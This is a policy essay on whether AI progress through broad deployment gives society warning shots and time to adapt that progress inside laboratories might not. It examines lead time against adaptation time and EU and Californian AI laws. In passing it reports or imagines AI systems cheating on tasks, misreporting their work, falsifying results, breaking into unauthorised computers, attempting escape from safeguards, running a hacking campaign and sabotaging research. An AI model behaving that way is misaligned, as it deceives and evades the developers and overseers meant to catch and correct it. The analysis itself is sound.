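# Warning shots and the time society has to adapt: AI progress through broad deployment compared with progress inside laboratories

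## Two routes for AI progress, and what a warning shot is

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change a society by two routes. In diffusion-led progress, companies, public offices and private users put AI systems to work in one job after another, and the change comes from the sum of many ordinary uses. In lab-internal progress, the decisive advances come from AI doing AI research inside the few companies that develop it, well ahead of anything those companies sell.

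People have often learned about the dangers of a technology from its accidents, and the two routes differ in how many accidents the public sees and how early. A recurring argument in debates about AI risk is therefore that society will get warnings and have time to change its rules if AI spreads through the economy, but may get neither if AI improves itself inside laboratories. The argument depends heavily on the idea of a "warning shot", which writers on the subject define in several incompatible ways.

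### An insurer and a laboratory

Suppose an insurance company uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) to handle its simplest phone calls, about changed addresses and lost documents. The agents do well enough that the company gives them small claims in the second year, and by the fourth they have replaced much of the claims department. Banks, hospitals and town halls adopt agents at their own speeds. Along the way, one agent refuses valid claims from people with an unusual type of policy, and another pays a fraudster who has learned which phrases work. Customers complain, somebody sues, a newspaper hears of it, and the insurance regulator asks for records. Each of these is a feedback channel, a route by which evidence of an AI system's behaviour reaches people outside the company that developed it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad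 automation, not from R&D* predicts that AI's impact will look broadly like this, "diffuse and salient".

Now suppose that an AI company finishes training a system in January that can do most of the work of its research staff. The company runs a hundred thousand copies on its own computers to write code, design experiments and read the results, but does not sell the system. By April the copies have produced a better successor, which takes over the work, and the next one arrives in June. Customers are still using a model from the year before and notice nothing. If one of the internal systems falsifies a result or breaks into a computer it had no permission to use, only the company's employees could find out, and they read a smaller share of the systems' output each month.

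Parts of the second route are already ordinary practice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports figures from the companies themselves. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote it with, among others, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 they did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August they did 26%. The systems still cheat on some tasks, misreport some of their work and need people to step in. But developers use the relevant systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside being able to see it.

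A feedback loop could make such a company's progress far faster still, as better AI systems do more AI research and that research yields better AI systems. If the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without extra hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two things the loop can improve, capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform) and efficiency (the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks). Gains in capability alone will not sustain the loop, because the company then spreads the same computers over more tasks without adding automated researchers.

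Whether the loop is strong enough depends largely on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use r for the returns to research effort. Once AI does all of the research, progress fades if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite an analysis of historical data from three subfields of AI research, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. But the estimates rest on limited data, and it is unsettled whether experiments will need ever more computing power as the largest models grow, which may make the explosion impossible. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold, though newer systems are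 probably approaching it.

The two routes can run at once. The same model can answer an insurer's phones and write code for its developer, and a company can sell one model while using a stronger one in-house. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a mixed form, a "full-stack" explosion that takes in chip production and the industries behind it as well as software. This would spread power more widely than a software explosion, which would probably concentrate it in one country or company. Much of the disagreement is about which route comes first. Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before most other work, because the research is digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own trade better than any other. Epoch AI's researchers expect a large share of ordinary jobs to be automated first. On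 their view, the insurer's customers would have had years of experience with AI agents before the feedback loop inside the laboratory began.

### What counts as a warning shot

The phrase entered the AI safety literature in 2019 with an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano, according to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an online guide to the field. Its meaning has never settled. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases from other technologies, sets four neighbouring terms apart:

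| Term | What makes an event one | Is large-scale harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | A global catastrophe that raises concern about future catastrophes and so indirectly reduces existential risk | Yes |
| Fire alarm | It creates common knowledge that the time to act has come and that acting is socially acceptable | No |
| Warning sign | It increases concern about some category of existential risk | No |
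| Trigger event | A shocking, highly publicised incident that shows the public a critical social problem in a vivid way | No |

Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and also knows that the others know it, so nobody feels foolish for being the first to act on it.

The strict definition in the top row comes from *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. According to the entry, people also use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" more loosely to mean "warning sign". In an example from AISafety.info, an AI system tries to break out of its safeguards, and its operators catch it before it does any damage. This is a warning shot only in the loose sense.

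The strict sense also throws out a favourite example. AISafety.info calls the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 a notable warning shot, and AI Impacts rates the harm from that accident as "too small to measure". Yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades afterwards. (Regulation was already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants, so the accident does not deserve all the credit, or the blame.)

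Other writers define a warning shot by its effect on people's thinking. *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) requires an effect on a substantial fraction of the relevant actors, such as governments and AI researchers. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023) uses a related term and does not tie its definition to a particular event. A risk awareness moment is a point in time after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high among the relevant audiences that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Either a failed AI system or a book could bring one about.

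*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* includes an objection to such definitions from the essayist Gwern Branwen, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An incident that alarms one observer can look like an easily patched bug to another, because nothing bad happened that time. A promise to take the risk seriously after a warning shot therefore commits a person to very little, since that same person will decide whether one has occurred.

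The most workable definition of a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger from AI credible to people who can act. A fatal accident can qualify, and so can an event that hurts nobody. The danger has to go beyond the event itself, so a chatbot's mistaken refund does not count if the company learns only about refunds from it. The event also has to persuade particular people, such as ministers, judges, company boards or engineers. Surveys, votes and testimony can later show whether it did. The definition does not require those people to act, because then the claim that warning shots lead to action would be true by definition and could not be tested. As Gwern points out, nobody can be certain on the day of an event that it is a warning shot, so at that point it can only be called a candidate.

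### Four kinds of event

Candidates fall into four kinds: actual harm, near misses, demonstrations of a capability, and disclosures by an insider or an evaluator.

The simplest kind of warning shot is actual harm. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and compromised large amounts of private data. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists this among existing examples of AI-driven cyberattacks.

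A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have caused serious harm but did not. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists one such event among possible warning shots, an AI system that attempts a misaligned action (one its developers did not intend) and fails. Older industries take near misses seriously. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives an example from the nuclear industry, in which an American utility notified the federal regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility had been out of order for eight hours.

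For AI there is no such agreement. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies, found that regulations and databases differ on whether near misses count as AI incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes two of the definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", whereas a second collection, AIAAIC, covers events that become public and take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A breakout attempt that a company quietly contained could enter the first collection if someone reported it, but would not qualify for the second.

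Sometimes nothing goes wrong, and a system does something that people had thought was far off. The birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, is a partial precedent. AI Impacts rates the harm as none and the relevance to genetically modified crops as low, but still lists Dolly among the events behind the rise in European opposition to such crops in the late 1990s. Mad cow disease was in the news in the same years, so Dolly's effect is hard to isolate. A demonstration can instead produce enthusiasm. AI Impacts also has an entry for the "Sputnik moment", when a country sees that a rival has an ability it lacks and decides to catch up.

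A disclosure by an insider or an evaluator (an organisation that tests AI systems) is defined by how the evidence gets out. The event disclosed may be a harm, a near miss or a demonstration, so a single episode can belong to two kinds. In the Tuskegee study, researchers in Alabama left hundreds of Black men with untreated syphilis for decades before the public learned of it in 1972. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. In AI, the developer is sometimes the first to know. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own coding agent carried out most of the operation. If the company had kept quiet, the victims would have suffered the same harm, but legislators could not have learned from it.

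### Was the release of ChatGPT a warning shot?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a product launch that harmed few people, and the chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had published in 2020. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats the launch as a "focusing event", a political science term for an event that concentrates public attention on an issue. Earlier models had typically been released through technical papers or restricted access for programmers, but ChatGPT was available on a free web page, and millions of people tried it within days.

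AI rose quickly on the public agenda after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles from 18 widely read English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and the coverage tied AI more closely to dangers and risks. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in the spring of 2022, before the launch, and put the same questions to 504 a year later. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The number of AI bills proposed in Congress grew from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but no comprehensive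 federal law resulted.

ChatGPT launched while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, and the proposal barely addressed models that can serve thousands of uses. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and others pointed out the gap that August, and that the member states had begun work on it before the launch. He writes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". By June 2023 the European Parliament wanted dedicated rules for such models, and a version of them went into the final deal that December. Uuk helped shape those provisions, so he is not a neutral source, but Dragoș Tudorache, a lawmaker who co-led work on the Act, gave a similar account at the time. He said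 in a 2023 Courthouse News report that any remaining doubt about the need for rules had quickly vanished.

Governments elsewhere reacted too. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane examines the first international initiatives on generative AI, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the UK's AI Safety Summit. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that the British government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity.

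The sequence of events makes ChatGPT's role look more certain than it is. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences between their two surveys, when GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard also came out. Ryazanov and colleagues make no causal claim. Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied 3.8 million Twitter posts and found that the mood became more critical over the first two months, mainly because sceptics joined the conversation late. The early enthusiasts had not changed their minds. Officials may also have been responding more to AI's prominence than to its dangers. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* finds that regulation accelerated most sharply while journalism about AI was most enthusiastic, although its statistical tests could not establish whether attention drives regulation.

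ChatGPT's release was not a warning shot on the strict definition, because there was no catastrophe. It was not much of a trigger event either, because a company planned it and most people who tried ChatGPT were more amused than shocked. It was probably not a fire alarm, since that requires common knowledge that it is time to act, and Guest thought in April 2023 that several audiences had merely moved closer to a risk awareness moment. The release does meet the broader definition, as a demonstration of a capability. Many officials who could act came to expect worse from AI than they had a year earlier, and European lawmakers stopped doubting that general-purpose models needed rules. However, the danger that became credible was vague, and the release also caused a great deal of excitement.

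### The argument in four premises

The claim that the insurer's world gets warnings and time, and that the laboratory's world gets neither, breaks down into four premises:

1. Broad deployment makes AI's harms visible before AI can do irreversible damage.
2. Those harms teach lessons that hold for later, stronger systems.
3. Institutions act on the lessons in time.
4. Progress inside laboratories cuts the public off from such harms and lessons.

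The hopeful half of the argument depends on the first three premises together. A scandal over refused insurance claims helps little if its lessons apply only to that year's agents, or if the lessons carry over but the law comes after the damage. "In time" in the third premise refers to a comparison between lead time and adaptation time. Lead time runs from the first recognisable warning to the point at which a response comes too late. Adaptation time is how long institutions need to notice a danger, interpret it, decide on a response and put it into effect. The premise is true of a given danger when adaptation time is shorter than lead time.

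Faster AI progress would shorten the lead time without necessarily shortening the adaptation time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the mismatch with a thought experiment in which the technological change of the past century happens exactly as it did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments, courts and voters would face the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think about them. This worry applies to either route if AI speeds up technology in general.

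The fourth premise is about what people outside the laboratory can see. Guest allows for a takeoff so fast that it ends before the general public can change its beliefs much. However, a laboratory could move quickly under inspection or slowly in secret. Employees, outside evaluators and reporting laws are all feedback channels that can work whether or not a product is on sale, so how much the fourth premise explains depends on how well they work.

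## How long societies take to adjust

How long a society takes to adapt depends on the response required. A company can train its staff to recognize fake emails within a week or so, but a country needs years to secure the computers in every hospital. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to classify the possible responses.

### What adapting consists of

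Bernardi and colleagues trace the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes in five steps. A developer creates the capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Developers and governments can intervene early, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who gets access to it. Adaptation means reducing the damage at later steps, given the capabilities that already exist and how far they have spread. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

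One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to its recipient. Suppose the criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to reach its secret files. An avoidance measure makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, and the state can credibly threaten punishment. A defence measure makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. A remedy limits the damage once the criminal has the files and sells them to a foreign state. False documents among the real ones may mislead the buyer, and the government can give engineers who know the unwritten parts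 of the work reasons not to work for that state.

The false documents help only if the company planted them before the break-in. Most of the other measures also need preparation, so a society that waits until after the harm to look for a remedy is usually too late.

To choose ways of adapting to AI and keep them up to date, a society has to repeat three steps. It identifies and assesses the risks, identifies and assesses possible responses, and then carries out the best responses and measures whether they work. The results show what risk remains for the next round to address. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to do this its resilience.

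The information for the cycle can come from records of large training runs, tests before a model's release, statistics on how people use it, or reports of incidents. Earlier information leaves more time to adjust. DARPA and ARPA-H, two American government research agencies, invested in protecting infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws. But if a laboratory keeps its best model in-house, outsiders depend mainly on the training records and test results it shares.

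Societies can be slow to act even on dangers they understand. They took decades to act against smoking after its consequences were widely understood, and the causal link was much simpler than it often is with AI, whose part in a harm can be indirect and diffuse. Bernardi and colleagues argue that measures can stall because people in government, industry and the wider public do not share an understanding of what to do, because institutions lack money or expertise, or because countries fail to coordinate. Delay can also make the problem harder to solve. For instance, mass unemployment could lead to political instability, which would be more difficult to deal with than the initial job losses.

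### The adaptation buffer

When the danger is that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI, society gets some time from the way capabilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power to train an AI system. The function *H* (hardware) converts the money into a number of computing operations, and *A* (algorithms) converts the operations into performance, *p*:

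*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

As chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations, reaching a given level of performance requires less spending, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). The same spending also achieves higher performance (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and by the time smaller developers catch up, the leaders usually have something better.

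The cost of training an AI system can fall quickly. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a system to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020. By 2022, another company, Mosaic, said it could match GPT-3 at a tenth of that cost.

A dangerous capability will thus probably appear at a few rich companies before it reaches everyone else. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls this interval an adaptation buffer and argues against trying to permanently prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. Governments can track the most advanced models, because training one takes an enormous computing cluster. But helping a novice attack a power grid requires a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper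 to reach each year. A task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Governments enforcing a permanent ban would have to monitor more and more people, and the ban would become less effective over time.

Toner would use the buffer to prepare. Governments could help infrastructure operators rework their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment against pandemics. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity. Society can also lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back openly available versions of their newest models, and better forecasts and tests can let preparations start sooner. Poor testing by developers shortens it. Pilz and colleagues point out that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available,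 when the buffer has already passed.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of the current buffer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index of test scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found in May that the average lag since January had been four months.

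The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models matters more for defenders, and it appears to be longer. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the leading open-weight model with earlier closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different models and tests, so they do not show whether the gap is still narrowing. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

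All these figures count from the day a proprietary model became public. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The full buffer may therefore be longer than these figures, but people outside the laboratory can use the extra months only if someone tells them about those models.

The buffer helps much less against a danger from the leading systems. A misaligned model can do harm from inside its developer's computers, without anyone copying it. Toner excludes such risks from her argument because societies have long experience with people misusing powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to loss of control. One remedy they suggest is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, though this would work only while the agencies still had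 the power to do so.

Faster research inside laboratories could move the two kinds of lead time in opposite directions. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers might use automated workers to improve their own efficiency further. If rivals could not do the same, the leaders would pull ahead. A given hacking capability might then take longer to reach criminals, but society would have less time to deal with the leaders' own systems.

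### When a warning comes early enough

A warning is useful if the lead time exceeds the adaptation time, which is the sum of four parts:

**lead time > detection time + interpretation time + decision time + implementation time**

Detection ends when people who could start a response notice the evidence, and interpretation ends when they understand what danger it points to. One slow part can delay the whole adjustment, even if the other three are fast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a case from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had found the flaws, understood them and published the repairs. But users had not yet received the update, so an attacker could still have struck.

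As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that at today's pace, three years of AI progress separate the first warning from irreversible danger. Suppose also that institutions need two months to notice the warning, four to interpret it, ten to decide on a response and eight to carry it out. The total is two years, which leaves one year to spare.

If automated research makes progress ten times faster, the three years of progress take 3.6 months. Experts are still arguing about what the warning meant when the danger arrives, and the response comes more than 20 months too late.

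A much smaller speed-up would use up the spare year. Three years divided by two is 1.5, so in this example the response is late whenever progress is more than 1.5 times as fast as today.

When progress speeds up also matters. If it continues at the normal pace for a year after the warning and then becomes ten times faster, the remaining two years of progress take 2.4 months. The danger arrives after 14.4 months, still well before the response is ready. The response is ready in time only if progress stays at the normal pace for almost 23 months after the warning. An incident that people take seriously before AI research accelerates is therefore far more useful than the same incident afterwards.

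The example assumes that the danger depends only on AI research. Some dangers also require physical work, such as building factories or running slow experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A danger that depends on such work would give society more time to adapt than the arithmetic suggests. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the lead time in advance, so institutions cannot safely plan to use all of it.

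### How long AI laws have taken

The two-year response in the example is invented, but recent AI laws show how long real responses have taken. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and different parts apply from different dates.

The rules for high-risk AI, which cover areas such as employment, education and policing, have taken longest. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, according to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a move from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products, and a deadline at the end of 2030 for AI in certain large IT systems. The delay was meant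 to ensure that the necessary technical standards and support were in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a news item on the deal.

| Stage of the EU AI Act | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on certain practices apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
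| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products apply | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |
| Deadline for certain large IT systems | December 2030 | 9 years 8 months |

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch. That interval is a fairer measure of how the EU responds to a warning, although the AI Act was already under negotiation when ChatGPT launched. These rules were also among the quicker parts of the Act to apply.

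The EU passed the delay itself much faster. The Commission submitted its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. That was about eight months later and six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. So the same institutions can move several times faster when a deadline is close and enough of them agree. Postponing obligations is probably easier to agree on than creating them, although the law also contained some new prohibitions.

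California moved even faster with SB 53, a law about transparency and incident reporting at the largest AI developers. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction. But the process took almost two years if counted from February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed that September. Governments can occasionally agree even on a treaty within months, as they did after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

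These durations leave out the time people took to notice and interpret the problem before drafting a bill, and the time companies need to comply and regulators need to enforce the rule once it applies. Even so, the quickest of these laws, the EU's eight-month postponement, took longer than the gap between closed and open-weight models in any of the 2026 estimates. If lawmakers start work only when a dangerous capability appears at a leading developer, downloadable models will probably have it before the law takes effect. The gap is better suited to measures that organisations can take under existing law, such as repairing software, or to plans they have already made.

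### Could institutions speed up too?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published through the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will cause "asymmetric acceleration". Technology will speed up, but human thought, conversation and learning will not keep pace, and many institutions have rigid schedules. Lead time would then shrink relative to adaptation time, whereas the ratio would stay the same if AI sped up everything equally, including people.

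"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, the course they took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". A faster decision may therefore be worse, even if it comes in time. Institutions also learn by trial and error, and they may not get another chance if their first mistake is irreversible.

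AI could also speed up the response. Copies of the same AI system that does research for a laboratory could read incident reports for a regulator, look for flaws in hospital software or draft a law. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that recent trends could support about 25-fold annual growth in the number of AI workers, and governments could employ some of them. Pilz and colleagues expect that developers could use their most advanced models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them. In the illustration, a response that also became ten times faster would take 2.4 months and finish more than a month before the danger arrived.

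The disagreement is about how much of the adaptation time AI can shorten. Suppose AI makes most of the two-year response ten times faster but cannot shorten six months of it, because of a fixed parliamentary calendar and a court case. The response then takes 7.8 months instead of 24, which is still more than twice the 3.6 months available. To finish in time, the response could include at most about 40 days that AI cannot shorten.

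| Part of the adaptation time | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Searching logs, test results and incident reports | Getting access to evidence that a developer holds |
| Interpretation | Analysis, forecasts and follow-up tests | Persuading people who disagree about what an incident means |
| Decision | Drafting rules and comparing their likely effects | Elections, parliamentary votes and negotiations |
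| Implementation | Repairing software, drafting standards, designing treatments | Court challenges, safety trials, new equipment and staff training |

AI can probably considerably shorten the time that interpretation takes, because much of it is work of a kind AI already does in research. But officials would have to trust the result, and the AI doing the analysis might be closely related to the system under suspicion. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that if advanced models are difficult to control, they will also be hard to use in defence against other dangers. They also warn that some fields favour the attacker. A very capable model, for example, may not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

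Decisions are the hardest part of adjustment to speed up. A parliament can act between elections, so waiting for an election adds time mainly when the sitting majority opposes a response. Courts can issue emergency orders quickly, but a full case takes longer because both sides need time to find evidence and answer each other. AI could help the lawyers prepare, but it would still be wrong to skip the hearing. The need for consent can also slow purely technical defences. AI that protects critical networks may need legal permission to enter them and act without human approval, and protecting people from manipulation may involve monitoring their private messages.

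A society can still do some of this work before the warning. Parliament could decide in advance which test result would oblige a developer to stop, so that the debate does not use up the lead time. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing unnecessary obstacles to the use of AI in government now, and agreeing on how to share power before an intelligence explosion begins. But deciding early means deciding with less knowledge of the danger. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, for example, had a gap on general-purpose models.

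## Whether broad deployment produces visible harms and usable lessons

Broad deployment could give lawmakers some of the knowledge they lack when they write rules early. If insurers, hospitals and banks use AI for years before any system can do irreversible damage, their mishaps may show which problems need rules. This works only if people notice the mishaps and trace them to AI, and if the lessons still apply to the stronger systems that follow.

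### Why AI's rise might be hard to miss

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predicted that AI's impact will be "diffuse and salient". By diffuse they mean that automation will reach a large share of the economy, not just research jobs, and by salient they mean that most people will notice, for instance because many workers lose their jobs. They were arguing against the view, which they found in the writings of the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that AI will change the world mainly by speeding up research.

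Their economic argument is that an AI company looking for revenue has more to gain from automating ordinary work than from automating research. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. In official statistics, research by private firms accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and an academic estimate implies about as much again for publicly funded research. Together they account for roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Americans also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

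Erdil and Barnett argue that research is also harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, they judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies of a disease. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale, and to change public opinion profoundly, before AI produces explosive economic growth or much longer lives. They think the transition will take several years or even decades.

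The 20% figure measures economic value, so it doesn't establish which jobs will be automated first. A laboratory can automate its own research for its own benefit, even if research adds little to national productivity. Medical scientists are also a poor model for AI researchers, who handle no tissue and work almost entirely on computers.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so a laboratory with a million automated researchers and no additional chips might soon run out of useful work for them. How soon depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At a value below 1, a shortage of one input limits output no matter how much there is of the other. One study of American manufacturing found a value of 0.7 for labour and capital. Erdil and Barnett calculate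 that at this value the software feedback loop would slow to a stop before efficiency had improved tenfold, but they know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

AI systems already do about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, which suggests that AI research may be among the earlier jobs to be automated. This is still far from the full automation that Erdil and Barnett discuss, and call centres or accounts departments may be fully automated sooner.

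Even if ordinary jobs do go first, mass layoffs would mainly show people that AI can do those jobs and that employers will use it. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI would not learn from this whether a more capable system would deceive the people supervising it. Losing her job might make her more willing to listen to warnings about deception, but those warnings would still need separate evidence.

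### Learning from use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, and they explain how mistakes along the way could make later systems safer. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Electric motors made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

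AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

Deployment can reveal faults that testing misses, as it did with a tool from the health software company Epic. The tool predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests the tool had partly been "predicting" a diagnosis that somebody had already made. The failure came to light because hospitals record who gets sepsis.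 The lesson applies to any predictive system, since none should use an input that depends on the outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will keep finding faults this way because they hand over responsibility in stages. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws and try to steal them. Its owner would switch it off long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. Self-driving car companies worked in stages for more than two decades, starting in easy conditions and using the data to improve the cars before moving on to harder conditions. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence.

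The essay's optimism rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress inside laboratories matters little to them. Narayanan has since said, in remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, that even AI that improves itself would follow these patterns. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts their points about slow diffusion but argues that they understate how far AI could change what it means to be human. For warnings, the bigger gap is that damage could come before deployment, as it would if a system sabotaged research inside its developer's own computers before any hospital had tried it on a minor task.

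### OpenAI's policy of gradual release

Under a policy called iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a series of gradually stronger models, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

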